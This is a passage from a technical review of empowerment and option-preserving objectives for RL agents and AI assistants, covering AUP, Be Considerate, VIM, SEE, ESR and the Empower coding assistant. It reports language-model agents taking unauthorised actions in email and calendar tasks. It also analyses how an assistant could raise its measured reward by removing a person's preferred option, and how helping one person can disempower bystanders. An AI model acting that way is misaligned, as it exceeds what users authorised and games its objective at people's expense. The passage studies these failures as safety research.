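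Later work keeps the comparison with inaction but changes the quantity compared. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't see the whole state by penalizing changes in the auxiliary utility they expect given their beliefs. This penalty is one of five terms in a strict order of priority and ranks above the task reward, so better task performance can't make up for a loss of options. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the value functions with scores from any set of evaluators, including smaller language models, and raise or lower the penalty according to how often harm occurs.

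Language models don't seem to protect options by default, even in the simplest of these tests. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on a text description of the box gridworld that didn't mention safety. Both mostly pushed the box into the corner, which saved two steps. Asking them to reason step by step made almost no difference, and when they reflected on their rewards between attempts, one concluded that it should never move away from the goal. With a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, both usually learned the detour within three rounds. But the warnings came from the designer's hidden score, so the models were learning a rule about this box rather than a general concern for keeping options open.

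Another way to test such agents is to check whether the user authorised each action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, reports that 11 leading models took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous. Many of these actions, such as writing to the wrong person, do not reduce the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so a penalty for the agent's lost options might not prevent them.

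### Whose options?

All three objectives measure what the agent itself could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and future tasks. In the earlier example of the machine that opens one of the three rooms for a person, the machine treats the person as part of the transition function. If its model predicts that the person will go to $x_1$, then A and B both lead only to $x_1$, and the machine incurs no penalty for opening A instead of B, although the person has lost two options.

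Turner agrees that preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals needn't preserve anyone else's. Turner sees this as a reason to want corrigible agents, which let people correct and redirect them. If an agent keeps its own options open and people can freely use it for their purposes, its options are in effect theirs. This helps whoever controls the agent but does little for people who can't give it instructions.

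Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, score the agent's effects on other people directly. The agent finishes its task, and then others use the same environment. The designer supplies a set of value functions $V$ that these others might have, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives its own reward times $\alpha_1$, plus a bonus of $\alpha_2$ times one of the following (they also discount the bonus by one step):

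- the average value, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$;
- the worst case, $\min_V V(s')$, over the value functions with positive probability;
- the average of $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state, so that the agent loses by making others worse off but gains nothing by making them better off.

In the machine example, suppose the person wants one of the three outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. The average value is 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C. The worst-case value is 0 for A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C. Both measures rank B first, but only the worst case distinguishes A from C, because a person who wants $x_2$ has no chance of getting it in A.

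Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the average-value version with a future-task agent, without a baseline, that expected to do the next cook's task itself. Each entry gives the extra steps taken by the agent and then by the next cook:

| Kitchen | No extra reward | Future tasks of the agent itself | Value to the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the fridge open | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
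| Peanuts, next cook allergic | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt, next cook shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheating the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

When the agent and the cook have the same abilities, protecting the agent's own options also protects the cook's. This no longer holds when the cook can't do what the agent can. An agent without a peanut allergy wipes away the peanuts but doesn't disinfect the surface for a cook who has one, and a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook can't reach it.

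A second version counts the skills that other people could still use. In a building with a locked mail room, the agent must leave the only key somewhere when it is done. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, it left the key in the nearest place, which two of five people could enter. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it walked further to a room that four of them could enter, and with $\alpha_2 = 25$, it left the key in the common area.

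More care for others isn't always better. In a workshop where the agent and a second worker each made a box, a small $\alpha_2$ led the agent to return a key that the second worker needed, with almost no loss of reward. At higher values, the agent carried materials for the other worker, and their average reward fell. In another test, an agent that gave a lot of weight to one person's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third person to take a longer route. Such harm to bystanders matters more when an assistant tries to increase one person's empowerment.

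A penalty for harming others can also make an agent less willing to help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the overall share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

The method in *Be Considerate* also requires knowing roughly what other people want and can do, whereas AUP can use random goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess may lead the agent to do harm. Their agent would have protected the allergic cook only if someone had told it that the next cook might have an allergy. The method also requires comparing values between people whose rewards may be on very different scales. And because the bonus arrives only when the agent finishes,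 an agent that expects a negative bonus may put off finishing or never finish.

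## Agents trained to seek empowered states

Most of the agents so far lived in small worlds where a program can list every state. In larger worlds nobody can calculate empowerment exactly. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that the running time of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm grows as $N^K S^2$, for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. With five actions, five steps and a grid of 400 cells, $N^K S^2$ is 500 million, which a computer can manage. Adding one box that could be in any cell multiplies the number of states by about 400, and the running time by about 160,000. If the agent sees the world as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are $2^{400}$ possible states.

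Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that an agent can learn from experience. The estimate then becomes the agent's reward, so the agent will go wherever the estimate is high, even if the estimate is wrong and the agent has little control there.

### Recovering actions from their results

Mohamed and Rezende's method, usually called VIM, uses a neural network as a decoder. The decoder receives the state where the agent started and the state where it ended up, and assigns a probability $q$ to each sequence of actions that the agent might have taken in between. For any decoder,

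$$I(A;S') \;\geq\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S')\big]$$

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are correct, and any error makes the right-hand side smaller. The agent can estimate the right-hand side by acting and checking the decoder's predictions, so it doesn't need to know the transition function. Training alternates between improving the decoder and changing how often the agent tries each sequence.

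With all three actions equally likely in room B, an untrained decoder that gives each action a probability of 1/3 produces a bound of 0. A decoder that gives the correct action a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each raises the bound to 1.26 bits, and a perfect decoder gives the true value of 1.58 bits. In room C, the outcome contains no information about the action, so no decoder can get above 0 on average, and one that gives a single action 0.8 and the others 0.1 each gets −0.74 bits. Poor decoders therefore underestimate a room's empowerment.

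Mohamed and Rezende compared VIM's estimates with exact five-step empowerment values in grids of up to 400 cells, and the two agreed closely on which cells were best. They then tried worlds too large for the exact calculation. In a room with a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. Other agents, rewarded only with estimated empowerment, built walls to hold back flowing lava or kept away from a predator.

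Zhao and colleagues' method, LatentGCE, avoids a decoder by using neural networks to translate observations and action sequences into lists of numbers for which the linear approximation roughly holds. Water-filling then gives the capacity directly. Their agent swung a pendulum upright using only images of it, while VIM failed to give the upright position a high score. They also added estimated empowerment to the reward for reaching a goal through one of two tunnels. With a larger weight on empowerment, the agent chose a wide tunnel over a narrower one that was closer to the goal.

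Both methods measure open-loop empowerment, which assumes the agent fixes its actions in advance. This describes a walking robot's abilities poorly, because the robot has to keep correcting its balance.

### Skills as estimates of empowerment

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed action sequences with skills, which are learned policies that can react to what happens. In its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), each skill has a code $z$, which is a point on a sphere. The agent draws a code at random in some state $s_0$ and follows the matching skill. A classifier then estimates the code from $s_0$ and a later state. If the classifier can usually recover the code, the skills lead to different states, so the agent has many options in $s_0$.

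At each step, the skill earns a reward that depends on how much more probable the true code is given the new state than it was beforehand. Averaged over codes, the discounted total is a lower bound on empowerment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_{k+1})}{p(z)}\Big] \;\leq\; I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0) \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}(s_0)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the code, $q$ is the classifier's estimate, and $S_+$ is a randomly chosen future state, with later states less likely to be chosen. The middle term is the effective empowerment of the current skills, and $\mathcal{E}(s_0)$ is the potential empowerment, which the best possible skills would achieve. The first gap comes from errors in the classifier and the second from shortcomings in the skills.

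Suppose an agent in room B has three skills and a perfect classifier. If each skill takes a different exit, the estimate is 1.58 bits. If two of the skills both take action 1, the classifier can't distinguish them, and the estimate falls to 0.92 bits. The room hasn't changed, so a low estimate can mean either that a state offers few options or that the agent hasn't yet learned to use them.

Ji and colleagues then train a second policy, called the seeking policy here. Its reward in each state is the average estimated value of eight randomly drawn skills there, so it learns to go where the skills would have the most distinguishable results.

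Learning good skills for every possible starting state would take far too long, so each episode has two stages. The seeking policy runs for 100 steps, then a randomly drawn skill runs for the next 300 steps in the robot tasks or up to 900 in the game. The agent therefore practises its skills mainly where the seeking policy takes it.

If room B had a waiting action, the seeking policy would enter B and wait, like any agent rewarded for empowerment. The wait would end at the time set by the timetable, and a random skill would then take one of the exits. Ji and colleagues describe the two stages as accruing empowerment and spending it. The skill is not directed at any particular goal. An agent with a task in $x_1$ would still need a way to decide when to stop waiting and which skill to use.

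The guarantee of a lower bound also weakens in practice. Ji and colleagues prove that alternately refitting the classifier and improving the skills never lowers the effective empowerment, but the proof assumes a perfect classifier, and a neural network won't be perfect. In the robot tasks, a classifier that used the true starting state tended to overfit, so they trained it on pairs of states from anywhere in a skill's trajectory. The earlier state in such a pair may already contain information about the code, so the estimate can include that information as well as what the agent could still bring about.

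### Results in four environments

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in three robot simulations and a game. Ant and AntSoccer put a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. In BuilderBench, a gripper can move three cubes. Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. In each case, the researchers chose which variables the classifier received, and this determined which changes counted towards empowerment. The policies could use the full observation.

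| Environment | Variables that count | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | all 42, including joint angles and the ball | walks to the centre of the arena | spread out from there |
| AntSoccer | the ball's position | walks to the ball | kick it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | the cubes' positions | moves behind the cubes and stays | knock them in different directions |
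| Craftax-Classic | the inventory | gathers materials and makes tools | build, mine and make more tools |

Ji and colleagues ran SEE and LatentGCE with five random seeds in each robot task, and VIM with three. VIM was unstable and hardly moved the robot in Ant or AntSoccer. With LatentGCE, the robot also stayed put in Ant. In AntSoccer it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the robot can do less with it. With both baselines, the robot disturbed the cubes without staying near them. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for these baselines because no complete public versions existed. On the pendulum, their versions behaved as Zhao and colleagues had reported, which gives some reassurance that the comparison is fair.

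In Craftax-Classic, the measure of success was the number of achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The agent earns no reward for them. SEE reached 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, counting both stages. Ji and colleagues report that, after the same amount of training, the best earlier result was about 5.5 for intrinsic exploration methods, which reward an agent for things like novelty. It is hard to tell how equal the training was, because the main text gives one billion steps for SEE, while the list of settings gives two billion and excludes extra simulated steps that trained the classifier.

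Experiments that removed parts of SEE show that a high empowerment estimate doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. SEE's classifier checks whether a learned summary of the state has moved in the direction of the skill's code, so a skill has to keep changing the state in a consistent way. When Ji and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible classifier, the estimated empowerment in Ant rose, but the robot explored less and ended further from the centre. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 for the full method. Without the switch between stages, the seeking policies no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or the cubes.

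The reward for a skill is a score for how well the new state matches the skill's code, minus the typical score for random codes. Subtracting the typical score makes the reward a lower bound on empowerment but discourages exploration, so SEE leaves this correction out for the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. In the game, the agent trained without the correction reached the most achievements, more than nine, but its reward wasn't a valid estimate of empowerment. The agent trained with the full correction throughout reached far fewer achievements than SEE.

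### Tools, shelters and survival

Earlier researchers predicted that agents seeking empowerment would gather resources, change their surroundings and try to stay alive. Ji and colleagues report all three behaviors in Craftax-Classic. The agent collects wood and saplings, builds a crafting table and uses it to make tools. It avoids or kills zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also surrounds itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appear at night, which Ji and colleagues call building a house.

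There is less evidence for these behaviours than for the achievement counts. The examples of tool use and survival each come from a single seed. Pictures from the other four seeds also show the agent placing objects around itself, so building wasn't limited to one run. However, the researchers selected these episodes and don't say how often the agent builds.

We would expect the objective to lead to survival, since a dead agent controls nothing. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent rewarded only for staying alive, and it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. This suggests the crafting isn't just a means of survival.

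The houses are harder to interpret. Placing a plant uses up a sapling and placing a table uses up wood, so both actions change the inventory, which is the classifier's input. An agent could therefore place objects to make its skills distinguishable and end up with something that looks like a shelter. The enemies may also matter, but showing this would require testing whether the agent builds less without them.

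### Which variables count

Ji and colleagues restricted the variables for two reasons. First, an agent can have a lot of control over things nobody wants it to vary. If health counted, for example, the agent could raise its empowerment by learning a skill that lowers its own health. Second, as Jung and colleagues found, even tiny differences count as separate results in continuous worlds without noise. A robot could get a high score by holding one joint at very slightly different angles for different skills. Ji and colleagues therefore also add noise to the robot states that the classifier sees during training.

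The choice of variables determines what the robot goes to, but the method still has to discover how to walk there and how to kick. Ant and AntSoccer use almost the same arena and robot, although the robot starts closer to the ball in AntSoccer. When all the variables count, the robot goes to the middle of the arena and can ignore the ball, but it goes to the ball when only the ball's variables count.

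In Craftax-Classic, the choice also nearly specifies the achievements used to measure success. The classifier receives 12 inventory entries, for six materials and six tools. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for getting one of these items for the first time, and another four are for placing something, which uses up materials. Only six, such as drinking water or defeating a skeleton, don't change the inventory. An exploration method that rewards novelty anywhere in the observation doesn't get this information about the achievements, which may account for some of SEE's lead. Rewarding an agent for novel inventories would be a useful comparison.

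Although the agent is told that the inventory matters, it still has to discover how to fill it, including that wood comes from trees and that most tools need a crafting table nearby. It gets no reward for any particular item, and having many of one material is worth little unless it lets the agent do more.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* that this kind of training can remove some irrelevant details automatically. Suppose two positions in a maze differ only in the colour of the walls, which the agent can't change. The same skills then lead to the same results in both, so the colour doesn't help to identify the skill, and a classifier that keeps only useful information will ignore it. But the agent can control its health and joint angles, so by the same theory the learned representation will keep them under suitable conditions.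 To leave them out, someone has to judge what is worth controlling, which again raises Sen's question "Choice of what?" and can't be settled with more computing power.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

SEE learns by trying its skills in the world. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment using only recordings of other agents. The recordings include states, actions and next states, but not the agents' goals.

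To score a set of skills, one only needs to know how likely each skill is to lead to each future state. Let $M_z(g; s,a)$ be the probability that skill $z$ leads to the future state $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, with later states less likely to count. It satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

$$M_z(g; s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,[g = s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar{M}_z(g; s')$$

The bracket is 1 if $g$ is the present state and 0 otherwise. $\bar{M}_z(g; s')$ is the average of $M_z$ over the actions the skill might take in the next state $s'$, so the second term passes back the probabilities from $s'$. A neural network can learn these probabilities from single recorded steps, even if no recorded agent followed the skill from beginning to end. If one recording shows an agent entering room B and another shows an agent leaving B for $x_2$, the network can learn that a skill could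 do both. Garg and colleagues train 50 skills this way, adjusting them to make their futures easier to tell apart, and then calculate how much information the skill's identity carries about the future state.

If nobody in the recordings took action 2 in room B, however, the recordings don't show that the agent could reach $x_2$ from there. Garg and colleagues limit how far the skills can depart from recorded behaviour, because the network's predictions become unreliable for unfamiliar actions. The strength of this limit has to be set correctly to within about a factor of ten. In one soccer dataset, almost every recording near the ball showed the robot dribbling. When the limit was too strict, every skill involved dribbling too, and the map of empowerment had a hole where the ball was.

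With suitable settings, the maps look reasonable. Garg and colleagues used OGBench, a collection of robot tasks with recorded data. In the soccer arena, empowerment peaks around the ball, drops when the robot kicks the ball away, and rises again as the robot catches up. In a maze, it is highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. In another maze, it drops sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, like room C. When a robot arm lifts a cube, empowerment falls because the gripper has to stay closed to hold it. Nobody can compute the true values in these environments, so the researchers could only check whether the maps made sense. Four existing estimators, which they adapted to recorded data, did worse, although three of them measured a different quantity, based on single actions instead of skills.

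Garg and colleagues also used the estimates to help agents explore when the only reward was for reaching a goal. An agent that earned a bonus for its present empowerment might never leave room B, so they based the bonus on the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's path, before or after the present step. Going through B and on to $x_1$ then earns as much as waiting in B. This simple change avoids the waiting problem, at least when the agent is meant to pass through empowered states on the way to something else.

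The bonus improved on a standard goal-reaching agent in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, with five seeds each, and made little difference in the other four. It also helped in several tasks when combined with other exploration methods. But the best weight for the bonus was chosen separately for each combination, usually from three candidates, and the standard agent had no equivalent setting. In a cube task, the smallest weight helped only slightly.

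### Do people explore this way?

If people seek empowerment too, they should prefer actions that give them more to do later. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) tested this with records of 29,493 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover up to 720 others. The game has no score. Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements players can make by combining it with something else. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one.

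This is a count of options, which is close to empowerment in a world without chance. Players don't know the counts in advance, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, from the meanings of the words, which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Predicted empowerment (coefficient 0.38) explained the choices better than a preference for rarely used elements (0.22). Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others.

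Players may just want their combinations to work, which could be mistaken for seeking empowerment because failed combinations provide none. In another analysis, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's actual rules, still had an effect, but its coefficient was only 0.08. A desire for immediate success therefore probably explains much of the main result.

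The effect also depended on people understanding the elements. In an online experiment, 97 people played a similar game with the usual names and pictures, and 98 played a version with the same underlying rules but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment predicted choices only in the first version. This suggests that people rely heavily on what they already know about the world, which SEE has to learn from scratch. It doesn't count against the theory, because people can hardly seek options they can't foresee.

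Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, studied people playing Crafter. They let 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. For each player, they calculated the one-step empowerment of every state from the transitions the player had experienced, and added up the results. Players with higher totals tended to reach more achievements, among both adults and children, and so did players who visited a wider variety of states. The amount of new information players gathered was related to achievements only in adults.

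These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. The measure treats the results of untried actions as completely unpredictable, which gives unexplored states low empowerment, and then sums empowerment over states. A player who gets further in the game for any reason will have tried more actions in more states, and so will tend to have a higher total. This makes it hard to tell whether a player was seeking control or gained it while looking for something else, such as diamonds. Lidayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the results are sensitive to their choice of variables, which were the object in front of the player, the inventory and any improvement in health or other needs.

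They trained agents to seek variety or new information, and the adults outperformed both kinds of agent on nearly every measure of exploration. They didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating empowerment at this scale required too much computation. SEE makes it possible to compare such an agent with the adults, but the comparison would be uneven. Ji and colleagues' agents trained for at least a billion steps, while the adults, who had never seen the game before, took about 2,700 actions each.

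## Assistants trained to increase a person's empowerment

Unlike the agents in the previous section, which sought control for themselves, an assistant can be rewarded for increasing a person's control. This is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to know which outcome the person wants. With this reward, the machine that opens one of the three rooms for a person would open B, where the person has the most empowerment.

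The usual alternative is to watch what the person does, infer their goal, and help them reach it. This works well when the inference is right, but it can be wrong because people make mistakes, change their minds, and want things the designer never listed. If the machine wrongly concludes that someone wants $x_1$ and opens room A, that person can no longer get $x_2$.

Real assistants can also leave people with less control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, finds that severe disempowerment occurs in only a small percentage of conversations, but that potentially disempowering conversations still happen thousands of times a day. It suggests that training for short-term user satisfaction may be part of the cause, and calls for assistants that support human empowerment.

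### Clearing the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ is the weight on empowerment. If heavy objects block a hallway, this assistant should move them so that the person can walk through, rather than carry the person to the destination it predicts.

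They tested the idea in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. The person couldn't move the blocks, but the assistant could. With the person in the centre and a block on each side, the results over 100 trials were:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
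| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the block stayed there. The empowerment assistant always freed the person, but it took almost twice as many steps as goal inference with a good list of candidate goals.

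To estimate empowerment, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and counted the different final states. For continuous worlds they used the variance of the final states. Both estimates are reasonable if actions have reliable results, but they would give room C the same score as room B, because chance spreads out the results as much as choice does. The variance estimate was good enough for a study in which a copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. The copilot learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed it more often.

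### Learning from what the person does

Random simulations become less useful as the world grows, since most random sequences achieve nothing. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore measure the person's effective empowerment, which depends on how the person really behaves. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), maximises

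$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state, with later states less likely to be chosen.

To estimate the mutual information, ESR trains neural networks to predict future states with and without knowing the person's latest action. The assistant's reward is the log-probability that the first prediction gives to a state that later occurs, minus the log-probability that the second gives it. If the person in room B uses each exit equally often and leaves for $x_2$, knowing the action raises the probability of $x_2$ from 1/3 to 1, and the assistant receives a reward of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. In room A, the action doesn't change the prediction, so the reward is zero.

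The main test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A neural network trained to imitate human players took the part of the person. The average rewards were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

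ESR did best in every kitchen. The comparison with the random assistant is the most informative, because that assistant matched or beat AvE and reward inference in most cases. ESR improved on it by 21% to 40%. In one episode, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This made the person's choice of pot matter, but helping in this way isn't always the fastest way to make soup.

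Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. They assume that the person's goal comes from a uniform distribution and that the person chooses better actions more often, with a parameter $\beta$ that is higher for more rational people. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over all possible goals. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward. This is a weaker result than it may seem. For a given level of empowerment, the guaranteed reward shrinks as $\beta$ grows, so the most rational people get the weakest guarantee. The proof also relies on the effects of any one action fading over time, which isn't true of irreversible choices such as leaving room B. In that limit, a person's action helps to predict the distant future only because it shows what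 the person wants.

The assumption that goals are evenly spread also hides a problem with effective empowerment. Suppose a person in room B takes $x_1$ 90% of the time, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ 5% of the time each. Their effective empowerment is 0.57 bits. If the assistant closes the exit to $x_1$ and the person then chooses evenly between $x_2$ and $x_3$, their effective empowerment rises to 1 bit. An assistant that has learned this person's habits can therefore earn more reward by taking away their favourite option. Potential empowerment doesn't have this problem, because closing the exit would lower it from 1.58 bits to 1.

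### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption. The programmer accepts it and has to repair the rest. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

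The training data consists of finished programs. For each program, the method picks a random point and asks a language model how likely the text after that point is, given the text before it. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. Write $\ell_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ tokens of the program and $\hat{\pi}$ for the probabilities the model gives. The method finds the longest continuation that satisfies

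$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

and trains the assistant to suggest exactly those $i$ tokens. The threshold $\eta$ is the total surprise that the method allows in one suggestion, so the probability of the whole continuation must be above $2^{-\eta}$.

Suppose the model gives the next five tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first four together have a probability of 0.82, and all five have 0.33. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation's probability must be above 0.80, so the suggestion ends after the fourth token and the programmer writes the fifth. With $\eta = 4$, the limit is about 0.06, so the suggestion includes the fifth token and continues.

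The argument that this empowers the programmer starts from the information that the programmer's next token, $\ell^H$, carries about the future text, $\ell^+$:

$$I(\ell^H; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \;\leq\; H(\ell^H \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so writing it gives the programmer little effective empowerment. The assistant should write such tokens and bring the programmer to a point where the next token matters more. Ellis and colleagues don't know the programmer's probabilities, so they estimate the entropy from the language model's probability for the single token that the programmer wrote.

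### Results with simulated and real programmers

In the simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. At each turn it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The table gives the results for one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, with two simulated programmers, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B:

| Assistant | Solved (Gemma) | Accepted (Gemma) | Solved (Llama) | Accepted (Llama) |
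|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Trained on 10-token completions | 6.2% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| Trained on 20-token completions | 7.0% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 16.5% |

With Empower, the simulated programmers solved far more problems. Short suggestions from an untrained assistant were sometimes accepted more often, but they led to fewer correct programs. Empower also had the highest success rate with two other assistant models, although with one of them its lead, 21.8% to 19.8%, was within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, which seems too high. In the full results, the gains over training on 20-token completions range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%.

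Two features of the simulation probably favour a cautious assistant. The programmer can't delete code, so any bad suggestion it accepts stays in the program. The programmer is also a larger model than the assistant. Ellis and colleagues don't report how often the programmer solves the problems alone, so it is hard to tell whether Empower helped or just did less harm than the other assistants.

A double-blind study with 18 people compared an assistant trained with Empower to the untrained model, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order.

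| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. The study doesn't report whether they solved more problems or finished sooner, so it doesn't show that the assistant made them better programmers. It also didn't test an untrained assistant with equally short suggestions, so some of the preference may be for brevity.

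### Is predictable text a good stand-in for low empowerment?

If a token is nearly certain, it carries almost no information, so the programmer loses almost no effective empowerment when the assistant writes it. The argument is much weaker in the other direction, because unpredictable text needn't be important. A programmer who is equally likely to call a variable `i` or `j` makes a 1-bit choice, and so does one who is equally likely to choose either of two algorithms. Anyone who reads the future text can recover either choice, so each counts as 1 bit of effective empowerment. Salge and colleagues found the same problem with agents that can sense all their past actions.

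Ellis and colleagues set the threshold $\eta$ to 0.32 in the simulations but to 4 in the study with people, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer the higher value. If a programmer has four equally likely ways to continue, each has a surprise of 2 bits, so with $\eta = 4$ the training examples can continue past this decision into the code that follows. The assistant that people liked was therefore trained to make some decisions for them. It made fewer than the untrained assistant, but "completes the obvious and no more" describes the version in the simulations better.

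Predictability also depends on the predictor. The language model that chooses where to stop is given the code but not the problem, so a line that is obvious to someone who has read the problem can count as a decision. The programs in the training data were attempted solutions by a language model, which may be uncertain at different points than a person would be.

Finally, a choice can matter even when it is predictable. Someone who always takes $x_1$ in room B has no effective empowerment there, even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ are also available. If the assistant only suggests $x_1$, the person can reject the suggestion and keeps those options. Ellis and colleagues propose extending the method to assistants that take predictable actions automatically. If such an assistant takes $x_1$ on the person's behalf, the person loses $x_2$ and $x_3$, but their measured empowerment doesn't change. This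 would be a serious problem for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The experiments tested a rule for when to stop writing and did not measure empowerment. The rule works well, but one could also justify it by saying that an assistant should suggest only what it is confident about, so the rule's success is limited evidence for the theory behind it.

### When help for one person costs another

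All of these assistants serve one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander who shares the space but whom the assistant doesn't serve. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's expected discounted effective empowerment when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, the bystander disempowerment caused by a trained assistant is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

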